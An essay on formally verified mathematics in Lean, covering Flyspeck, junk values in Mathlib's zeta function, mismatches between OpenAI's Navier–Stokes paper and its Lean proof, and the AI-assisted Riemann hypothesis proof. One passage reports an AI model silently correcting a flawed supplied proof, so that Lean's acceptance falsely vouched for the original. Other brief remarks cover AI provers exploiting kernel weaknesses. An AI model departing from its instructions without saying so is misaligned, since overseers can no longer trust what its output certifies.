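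Scharf wanted a single constant for a different purpose, to bound how many balls fit in a finite container. The formal statement doesn't give such bounds, because it allows a different constant for each packing. For a packing of 500 balls, c = 500 satisfies it trivially, since there are never more than 500 centres to count. Scharf worked through the proof to calculate a constant that works for every packing. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, gives it as 24,373 and notes that it isn't the best possible. With that value, the bound on the density drops below 100% only once the container's radius reaches about 94,000 times that of a ball.

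Flyspeck proved the Kepler conjecture, but it didn't formally prove a bound on the number of oranges in a crate. A reader could still be misled into citing the formal theorem for such a bound.

The team also worded the statement to make it easy to check. It mentions only distances and numbers of points, so readers don't need to know how the proof assistant defines volume. But they have to get from there to the usual statement about density themselves, by a short step that no kernel has checked.

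Hales worries more about how Flyspeck combined results from two proof assistants. His team proved in Isabelle that a list of certain graphs, each a pattern that a counterexample might follow, was complete. Someone then translated this result by hand into the language of HOL Light, where the rest of the proof assumes it. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link" of the project, because a mistake there could ruin the proof even if both kernels had worked perfectly. The regress argument doesn't apply here, since both texts are formal and a program could in principle translate one into the other. Hales describes steps towards automating the translation from 2018, but in his account the work was still unfinished.

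### The definitions behind the classification

Flyspeck's statement fits on a few lines and uses familiar ideas. The formal classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom released in October 2026, is much harder to read. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so readers have to know exactly what is on the list. Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the 26 exceptional groups, so the statement relies instead on Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully.

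He thinks the best evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is a good argument against one kind of mistake, though it may sound circular. Suppose a slip in the definition of the Monster, the largest exceptional group, made it describe some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list. Since the Monster is a finite simple group, the formal theorem would be false, and nobody could have proved it.

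The proof does not protect in the same way against mistakes that make the list too broad. If somebody had worded one entry so loosely that it covered thousands of groups, the theorem would have been easier to prove than the real one. A machine can help people find such mistakes, for example by proving that each exceptional entry describes exactly one group, with the right number of elements.

People who write formal statements of unproved conjectures have no proof to reassure them that the statements are right. Buzzard mentions a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions in addition to Mathlib. If those definitions contain a mistake, the first sign may be that an AI system proves or refutes the "Hodge conjecture" suspiciously easily.

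### The zeta function at its pole

Even a statement built entirely on Mathlib can have a flaw that is easy to overlook. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type. Mathlib therefore sets 1/0 equal to 0, and authors who need to exclude division by zero add a condition to their theorems. Lean users call such arbitrary results junk values. The Riemann zeta function needs a junk value at 1 because it has a pole there, which means that it grows without limit as its input approaches 1.

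The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on the project that gave Mathlib its theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis. The first version of that statement followed the informal wording and didn't exclude the number 1, where the zeta function is undefined and Mathlib assigns it a junk value. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false even if the actual hypothesis is true. The junk value turned out to be (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, so the original statement was correct by luck.

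*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) prints Mathlib's statement, which now has the extra condition s ≠ 1. Schiller also confirmed that Alpöge's formal proof of November 2026 uses Mathlib's own definitions of the hypothesis and the zeta function. According to Fukui, others had already used two independent tools to compare the statement Alpöge proved with Mathlib's. The extra condition was already in place when the proof appeared, so nobody had to argue about it then.

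The same problem still affects related conjectures. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, a page of formal statements, deliberately leaves out the extended Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of zeta functions. Mathlib defines those functions only as infinite sums. Where such a sum doesn't converge properly, Lean returns the junk value 0. Each such point would count as a zero of the function, so the obvious formal version of the hypothesis would be false.

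### How hard faithful translation is

In these examples, a junk value risked making a formal statement false, but it can also let through a claim that ought to fail. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine a textbook whose author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines m as the least natural number n for which p(n, x, y) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x and y. The author then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

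The remark is true of every number, but r might not exist. If the polynomial is x + y − n, then x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n, so m, the least n without a solution, does not exist. An AI translating the passage may not notice this. Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set, so the formal text has m = 0 and r = 1. Lean then accepts a proof that 4 = 4, which is the remark for r = 1, even though the r in the original passage does not exist.

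Bastounis and colleagues say that a faithful translator would refuse to translate the passage when r doesn't exist. They prove that no program can tell, for every polynomial with at least nine unknowns besides n, whether r exists. This is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem in every case, and even a program that had the answers to it would fail at this one. Definitions with longer chains of "for every" and "there is" lead to still harder problems, with no upper limit. Bastounis and colleagues therefore call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

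The theorem is correct, but it assumes a translator that always gives a definite answer, is never wrong, and handles an infinite family of definitions, some of them extremely difficult. A human translator couldn't meet these requirements either. The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that can say what it doesn't know. Such a translator could write down the definition of m and leave "m exists" as an open assumption, and a careful referee would ask the author about the same assumption. Similarly, no program can decide which statements are provable, but people and AI systems still prove theorems.

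A theorem about the worst case doesn't show how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues report a more worrying case from Meta. In the spring of 2026, the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking for fidelity. People from the Lean community then examined the results. Meta said it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the project had succeeded with exactly the material already in Mathlib.

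These complaints come from an online discussion, not a survey of all 26 books, and newer models may do better. But even though the code compiled and AI checkers had reviewed it, users couldn't tell from either whether the statements were right.

### What it takes to check a written proof

Even if the formal statement is perfect, the informal proof may still be wrong. DeDeo and Duede set two conditions for a formal proof to correspond to an informal one. The first, adequate representation, requires the formal definitions and statements to capture the mathematics the informal proof is about. The second, tracking, requires every step of the informal proof to have a counterpart in the formal one, and the counterparts to depend on each other in the same way. A single informal step may become fifty formal ones, and the order of the steps may change, as long as the plan of the argument stays the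 same.

They illustrate tracking with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose there were one, N, and let M be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is a prime larger than N, a contradiction. The mistake is concluding that M must be prime. For N = 5, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. A correct proof uses only the fact that M has a prime factor, which must be larger than N. Lean has a formal proof of this theorem, but that doesn't make the faulty one correct. Leonhard Euler proved the theorem in a different way, and a formal version of his proof would be no evidence that Euclid's is correct.

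This matters for the Standard View, on which a written proof is correct if somebody could turn it into a formal one. If any formal proof of the same theorem were enough, the faulty argument about M would count as correct. The formal proof therefore has to correspond to the written one, and DeDeo and Duede argue that people can only gather evidence that it does. They may see that the two have the same structure, know that somebody wrote the formal proof by following the written one step by step, or find that one helps to explain the other, for instance because the formal proof fills a gap. When an AI writes the formal proof, people often don't know how closely it followed the text.

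DeDeo and Duede also say that philosophers, even Hamami, have not explained what makes a formal proof the counterpart of a particular written one. That seems a little unfair to Hamami. His three stages break up the steps of a particular proof until only formal steps remain, so the result would automatically correspond to that proof. But people rarely produce formal proofs this way.

Hales divides people who formalize proofs into "scribes", who copy the original faithfully, and "revisionists", who rebuild it into something better, and he counts himself among the revisionists. For Flyspeck he rewrote the whole proof of the Kepler conjecture as a book, which the team developed together with the formal proof. Each lemma had a seven-letter code that appeared in both texts, so people could still find its counterpart after it was moved or renumbered. Keeping the two texts consistent took considerable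 effort. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors in the original proof and a more serious one in its most technical part. Since they had rebuilt the proof, Hales and colleagues did not claim to have verified the original.

If readers care only about the theorem, the intermediate steps of its formal proof don't have to be meaningful. This came up soon after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A critic named Nielsen pointed out that one condition in it, apparently meant to describe some geometry, is defined as "True", so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the archive didn't contain a proof of the hypothesis. Schiller confirmed the observation but rejected the conclusion. A proof can include the step "2 = 2" and still be valid. Nothing useful follows from a condition that is always true, so if a later step had needed the geometry, the kernel would have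 rejected that step.

### The Navier–Stokes proof on paper and in Lean

The largest dispute about tracking so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For decades nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", that is, stop being smooth after a finite time. The question was one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had proved blow-up can happen. It published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof, and *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* reports that verifying the proof in Lean took 17 hours.

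A month later, Bastounis and colleagues compared the two proofs and found that they differ. They accept that the Lean proof establishes blow-up, as it does, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They object that people may mistake the Lean proof for a guarantee of the 166 pages.

They explain that such differences arise because the AI uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its formal proof until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the formal proof proves the formal statement the AI was given, but doesn't compare it with the written proof. If the written proof contains a real mistake, the AI can only succeed by departing from it.

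They tried this on a small scale by asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to formalize a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof they supplied wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted "the proof" would have wrongly concluded that the supplied proof was correct.

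In OpenAI's own work they describe two mismatches in detail. GPT-6 Astra pointed out both when they asked it about the passages concerned.

One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which is about reversing a certain kind of differentiation for functions of two periodic variables. The paper bounds the derivatives of the result, up to order m, by derivatives of the original function up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean theorems need derivatives up to order m + 5, so they are slightly weaker.

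The written version of this step is correct and easy to check by hand. The proof splits the function into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers, and has to show that a sum over all these pairs is finite. The four extra derivatives multiply each term by about 1/|k|⁴, and reversing the differentiation multiplies it by |k|, which leaves 1/|k|³. The number of pairs at a distance of about R from zero grows in proportion to R, so the sum behaves like the sum of R × 1/R³, or 1/R², which is finite. The Lean proof has a fifth derivative and uses 1/|k|⁴ instead, which is more than it needs but does no harm.

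The other mismatch is in inequality (10.19), part of an argument that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in Lean also depends on how sharply that difference changes from place to place, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The proofs also differ, because the written one relies on a published theorem about operations called Riesz transforms, while the Lean one uses an easier special case.

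Neither example reveals an error in the paper, and both are minor compared with what Hales's team changed in Flyspeck. Whether "mistranslation" is the right word depends on what the Lean proof was for. OpenAI described it as a formalization of the "results" in its paper, which is accurate for the main theorem but not for Lemma 8.6 as written. Bastounis and colleagues expect that there are more mismatches in this proof and in the one about the related Euler equations that OpenAI published at the same time.

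OpenAI could make its Lean proof more informative about the paper by listing the places where the two differ. Axiom did this for the classification of finite simple groups, and readers learned a good deal about the published articles from its list of 34 noteworthy departures. Someone could also write a new paper from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would then have to check that translation too. But if the new paper listed the formal counterpart of each lemma, as in Flyspeck, readers would only have to compare the two statements of each lemma, because the kernel has already checked the formal proofs.

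People can rely on the Lean proof if they want to use the blow-up theorem, but to use Lemma 8.6 they have to check the paper's argument themselves or settle for the version that needs five extra derivatives.

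## Whether an unread proof gives knowledge: the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI published a paper alongside its formal Navier–Stokes proof, so people could ask whether the two matched. Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper, so, as Torres notes, nobody could mistake a check of the Lean code for a check of a written argument. But when kernels accepted the proof, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Mathematicians disagreed about whether anyone could be certain that it was correct.

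### What the hypothesis states

The zeta function adds up the reciprocals of the whole numbers, each raised to a power s:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler noticed that multiplying together one factor for each prime p, namely 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), gives the same total (Dunn, 2026, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*). This works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, and it means the function carries information about the primes. The sum has no total when s is 1 or less, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the extended function is zero only at points with real part 1/2.

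The zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given number can be from the standard estimate. For primes below a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't exceed about 550, and in general the error grows hardly faster than the square root of the given number. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about the zeros of the related Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

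Before 2026, people had computed more than ten trillion zeros of the zeta function and found all of them on the critical line. This was good evidence, but number theorists had a reason not to rely on it. The standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is too high in every case anyone has computed, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. The first number for which it is too low may have more than 300 digits.

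### A proof released as code

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released 175,187 Lean files, totaling 17,374,215 lines, and a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the files, with no comments explaining them. One of the five final theorems is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four state the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions.

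Alpöge had drafted a written version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and Theorem 1 began by noting that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. He thought it would be inappropriate to post something so unreadable. He also wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end of the work, and that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics it used. He felt unable to wait any longer to understand the proof, but promised to write it up properly.

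The note describes the argument only in fragments. The argument is based on Sergei Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That method counts the points on a curve by building a polynomial that vanishes many times at each of them. A nonzero polynomial of degree D that vanishes m times at each of N points must have N ≤ D/m, so a large m gives a good bound on N. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain have about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X.

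Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), gives the outline.

1. The arithmetic part concerns certain weighted sums over the primes up to x. It shows that they stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout certain long stretches of x, where ε can be as small as one likes. The theta lifts are needed here.
2. The analytic part shows that a zero to the right of the line would break this bound. A zero with real part 0.6, for instance, would make the sums swing by amounts that grow like x^0.6, but with ε = 0.01 the bound is x^0.59.
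3. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left either, and they must all be on the line.

Number theorists have long used arguments like the last two. The arithmetic bound is the new and difficult part.

### One day of checking

Volunteers began checking the archive within hours. According to Torres, Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it first, followed by Simon DeDeo. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepted every file. The independent checker nanoda also accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

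In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof are correct. They went through Buzzard's four questions in turn.

The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it long before Alpöge's proof existed. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. To check whether the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a short file that contains Mathlib's statement and imports nothing else. Two tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. To guard against kernel bugs, volunteers ran the exported file through several checkers written in different programming languages, including the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron. The communities declared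 "full confidence" in the result.

They were slightly early by one standard. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's default kernel was still checking the full exported file, and so was the official Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. But Lean's kernel had already accepted every file separately, and four other checkers had accepted the export. By late November, according to Fukui, Sutherland's records showed six kernels accepting the proof. Having several mattered because some of the code skips checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had got through in July by skipping such checks.

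Sutherland also connected the theorem to a statement that doesn't mention zeros or complex numbers. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if every whole number n above 5,040 satisfies

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is Euler's constant. (At 5,040 itself the divisors add up to 19,344, and the right-hand side is only about 19,237.) People had already formalized this equivalence, so they could combine it with Alpöge's proof to get a formal proof of Robin's inequality. Comparator accepted that too. This is useful evidence that Mathlib's statement means what it should, since a subtle mistake in the definition of the zeta function would probably have made the equivalence impossible to prove.

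### What people have explained so far

According to Rubinstein, a far shorter formal proof of the same five theorems followed on 25 November, written by Luke Sernau with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, and the original has about 150 times as many. At one line a minute for 40 hours a week, reading Alpöge's archive would take about 139 years, and reading Sernau's would take just under a year. Fukui quotes a notice in Sernau's files: "No mathematician has read it through". Six kernels accepted the compact edition on 26 November. Sernau's version is weaker confirmation than a proof by a different argument would be, because his team rewrote Alpöge's.

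Accounts for human readers appeared quickly but are incomplete. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but doesn't fully prove any of them. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that builds on Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. She states that she does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs.

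Both accounts therefore explain why a certain bound on the primes would imply the hypothesis, but neither proves the bound in a form that people can follow without Lean. Kernels have checked the whole argument, so this gap is not an error, but it is in the part that number theorists most want to understand.

On 24 November Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an online collaboration open to anyone. According to Fukui, one of its goals is a human-readable proof of the hypothesis and its generalization. Alpöge expects short arguments to follow fairly quickly.

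### The objection that nobody can be certain

The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants research to be free of dependence on AI companies, objected on the day of the release. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) holds that no human being can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that it is correct. The association thinks the hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that this proof doesn't advance understanding in the same way. It accuses AI companies of using such milestones for publicity. (The release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge denies that this was the reason for the timing.)

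The association published this before most of the checks had finished, but its claim about full certainty would still be true today, because six kernels could share a fault or set theory could be inconsistent. But no long proof meets this standard. The referees of the Kepler conjecture were only 99% certain of its proof, and mathematicians cited the classification of finite simple groups for decades while expecting its proof to contain errors. If knowledge required full certainty, people would not have known those theorems either, or most others in the journals.

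It is more useful to ask whether the checks were strong enough for this particular claim. People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Suppose that such a claim starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct. If a referee who catches four errors in five finds no mistake, the chance rises only to about 1 in 2,000. If the proof is instead accepted by a set of checkers that accepts one false proof in a million, the chance rises to 99%. Nobody has measured the checkers' error rate, and an AI that searches for proofs may find a kernel's weaknesses more often than chance would suggest. But to get a false proof accepted here, it would have had to find weaknesses in several independently written programs, including two with proofs of consistency. Maier quotes Sutherland's opinion that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

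If the proof relied on an unknown bug and the hypothesis were true anyway, people who believed it because of the proof would be right only by luck, like Kempe's readers in 1885, and few would say that these believers knew the theorem. So whether anyone now knows the theorem depends partly on whether the proof is valid, which nobody can establish with complete certainty. The same is true of any theorem that people believe because of its proof.

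A claim made by people on the same day shows how unreliable certainty based on human reading can be. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft had much of what the association asks for: a human author who could take responsibility for it and an expert reader, Brian Conrad. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil wrote that the draft was "so far looking good" and that he had "great faith in Brian's judgement". Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems. The number theorist Frank Calegari, however, wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on the blog Persiflage, that he had heard of sweeping claims by Masullo since around 2017 and that the reports had made him doubtful.

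Calegari accepts that Alpöge's proof is correct, but tells his students that understanding is the goal. Fukui goes further and calls the truth of the hypothesis settled. He thinks an explanation is still missing, and calls this gap an "understanding debt". On his account, the grounds for believing the theorem no longer belong to one person who has read everything. Different people wrote the statement, wrote the checkers and ran them, and each group can answer for its own part. This is a good answer to the association's complaint that nobody is responsible for the proof's correctness, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody understands the proof.

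The association's complaint about understanding has some merit, because in the past somebody who had a hard proof had almost always understood something new. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, reports a common feeling among mathematicians that proofs have always served as a proxy for human understanding. Alpöge understood a good deal, since he guided the work for about six weeks, but much less than the author of such a proof would once have needed to.

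### Perelman's preprints and the Clay rules

Mathematicians had accepted a famous proof that was never submitted to a journal before. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted three preprints online that proved the Poincaré conjecture. They were short and left out many details. Several teams spent years checking the arguments and filling in what was missing. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott's notes, published in 2008, took up 269 journal pages, and two other teams wrote accounts of similar or greater length.

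Perelman's case, like Alpöge's, shows that people can accept a proof without a journal's approval. But Perelman understood his proof and could answer questions about it, and other experts became confident in it as they came to understand it. For a few years they understood it only partly, and it might still have contained a fatal gap. People could rely on Alpöge's proof within days of its release, though they hardly understood it. Its readers have been trying to cut most of the text, whereas Perelman's had to add hundreds of pages to his.

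The Clay Mathematics Institute still requires the kind of acceptance that Perelman's proof received before it awards its million-dollar prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis. Fukui summarizes its rules as requiring publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. A committee of experts then examines the solution, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Perelman was not awarded his prize until 2010. An archive of Lean files is presumably not a qualifying publication, so the two-year wait for the Riemann hypothesis has probably not begun.

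Fukui argues that these rules were written when nobody could check correctness directly, and that this is no longer true for problems with an agreed formal statement. On 4 December, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but described an arduous journey from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote the rules. But it considers their principles still valid, and says that they concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

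Fukui is right that a two-year wait adds little to anyone's confidence that this proof is valid. The institute didn't express any doubt about its validity. It created the prizes partly to deepen human understanding, and it can reasonably decline to pay for a proof until somebody understands it. That decision is about what deserves a prize, so it is not evidence against the claim that the theorem is known.

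### Knowing that, knowing why and reusing the method

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published on the day of the release, Tao (2026) listed three new results in order of how far people had "digested" them. Alpöge had worked on all three with a great deal of help from AI.

| Result | What people could read on 20 November | Formal proof in Lean |
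|---|---|---|
| The Euler equations for fluids can blow up with no outside force | A paper written for human readers | Yes |
| The Navier–Stokes equations can do the same | A paper with a broadly clear strategy, which still needs proper writing | Yes |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis | No written proof | Yes |

Tao's ordering is helpful because the last column is the same for all three. How well people understand a proof is largely independent of whether a kernel has accepted it. Someone who asks whether mathematicians "know" the Riemann hypothesis may be asking about either.

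The evidence strongly supports the claim that people know the hypothesis is true. They have reason to believe it that doesn't depend on the reputation of Alpöge or Anthropic, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

They only partly know why it is true. Rubinstein and Holtz explain how the hypothesis follows from a bound on the primes, and the note gives some idea of how the theta lifts imitate Stepanov's method. But for now, the only answer to why the bound holds is that Lean accepts a proof of it. Reading all 112,827 lines of the compact edition might not help much, because someone can check every step of an argument and still not see what makes it work. Thurston made this complaint about proofs that settle a question without explaining the answer.

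Mathematicians can already reuse the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or a generalization. Those that need only the versions Alpöge proved are now theorems, though his work doesn't cover every family of functions for which papers assume the hypothesis. One example of a result that can now be used is Gary Miller's original primality test of 1976. Unlike the later Miller–Rabin test, which picks numbers at random, it tries every number up to a certain limit. The generalized Riemann hypothesis guarantees that a composite number has a witness below that limit. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that a limit of 2(ln n)² is enough, which is about 950,000 for a number with 300 digits. People can now use this test to prove that a number is prime without understanding the theta lifts in Alpöge's proof.

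Reusing the proof's method is harder. In a September post about the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) had warned that a solution generated mainly by AI might spoil such a problem "as a source of further advances". He thought solving that problem would have little direct effect on applications such as weather prediction. His warning applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because so many results depend on it, but number theorists also hoped a proof would give them new tools.

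Fukui thinks that only understanding can provide those tools, because "methods only travel through minds". That may be too strong, because Sernau and his colleagues used Claude to reorganize the whole argument in five days, before any person could explain it. An AI system may also be able to apply the method to another problem before anyone understands it. Alpöge expects the method to work for the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of zeta functions, but his archive contains no proof of that.

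## What happens when certified results outnumber their readers

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, and experts had examined its formal statement long before. Most formal proofs have neither advantage. AI systems now write them so quickly that in many fields nobody has time to read even the formal statements.

### How the cost of formal proof fell

Flyspeck took about 20 person-years, and the usual estimates for less famous mathematics were also discouraging. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes two. In 2008 Hales put the standard rate at a week of work per printed textbook page, or $150 a page at an outsourced wage. In 2014 Avigad and John Harrison estimated that an expert could formalize half a page to a page in a long day under ideal conditions. At a week a page, one person would need about five years to formalize the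 255-page proof that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable (built up from commutative pieces). The formal proof of that theorem, published in 2013, had 15 authors and more than 150,000 lines.

Bernstein thought such figures scared people off unnecessarily. Starting as a beginner, he wrote formal proofs for four of his own papers in a few weeks each, while the rest of the work on those papers took about a year in total. He estimated a few months each for two other papers, because no library covered the background. He also warned against generalizing from one author, comparing his evidence to a report of a single orangutan treating its own wound.

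AI systems soon took over most of this work. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that a collaborator suggested in February 2026 that AI models could formalize their papers. Within a month they had two joint papers formalized in Lean.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, seven months later, was much larger. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the first attempt failed because the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating. They succeeded with a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements, so that each agent can see what to prove next. In 11 days, dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, nearly all of which the final proof uses. Their human supervisor made short remarks about priorities, such as "Push Mazur to be done soon."

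The agents produced about six billion tokens (short pieces of text). At Anthropic's list price for a comparable model, that output would cost $300,000, or about two cents per line of Lean. This figure isn't what Anthropic spent, and it leaves out the text the agents read. Kevin Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize the same theorem with human contributors, but the two projects are not equivalent because he is following a more modern proof and writing reusable foundations.

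Buzzard had already put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, so the formal version barely raised anyone's confidence in the theorem. He was much more impressed by what it implied for new research, which he expects people to start formalizing as they do it.

None of the 13 million lines can enter Mathlib for now. The library doesn't accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. They already have about 3,000 proposed changes open, with more than 600 in the active review queue.

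### The unit distance problem and Connes's conjecture

Two results that OpenAI published in 2026 had very different receptions. The first, from May, disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points forming two unit equilateral triangles with a shared edge give five. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n.

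Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin saw the argument before it was announced, rewrote and checked it themselves, and posted a shorter version on the day of the announcement. They traced its main ideas to earlier work in number theory, and mathematicians soon accepted the result. It had no formal proof until June, when Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used one of the company's models to produce one.

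The second result, one of ten that OpenAI released on 1 August with complete Lean proofs, was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture is about recovering a group from its von Neumann algebra, a system of (usually infinite) matrices built from the group's multiplication table. This isn't always possible, because different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the hours on a four-hour clock, combined by addition, have the same algebra as the four settings of two light switches, combined by flipping. The two groups differ because flipping a switch twice undoes it, while one has to add 1 four times to get back to 0.

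Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that a group can be recovered from its algebra if the group has two properties. It must be ICC, meaning that it is infinite and every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹. It must also have Kazhdan's property (T), a strong restriction on how the group can act on infinite-dimensional spaces. A counterexample is a pair of different groups with both properties and the same algebra. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, explains that the groups in OpenAI's basic pair differ in much the same way as the clock and the switches, because one group has elements that return to the identity only after four steps and the other has none.

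Within a day, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups were not ICC. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other people found an apparent mistake in its group theory. People then argued about whether a machine had written the critique and whether its author's institution existed. Some asked language models which side was right. After four weeks, Kallel and El Louadi considered the dispute unresolved. On 13 September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, was still sharing the critique's abstract, which says that the critic had formalized two separate objections in Lean and that "the conjecture remains open."

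Lean can't prove both that certain groups are ICC and that they aren't, unless its kernel has a bug or its logic is inconsistent. The critic's formal objections are therefore almost certainly about something other than the groups in OpenAI's proof. Kallel and El Louadi report that OpenAI's formal statement includes the ICC condition with its standard definition. They still treat the dispute as one about fidelity, because the critic questions whether the lemmas used to prove the condition apply to the groups in the construction. But the kernel checks whether those lemmas apply. The theorem is that groups with the listed properties exist, so a lemma about the wrong groups would have left the proof incomplete.

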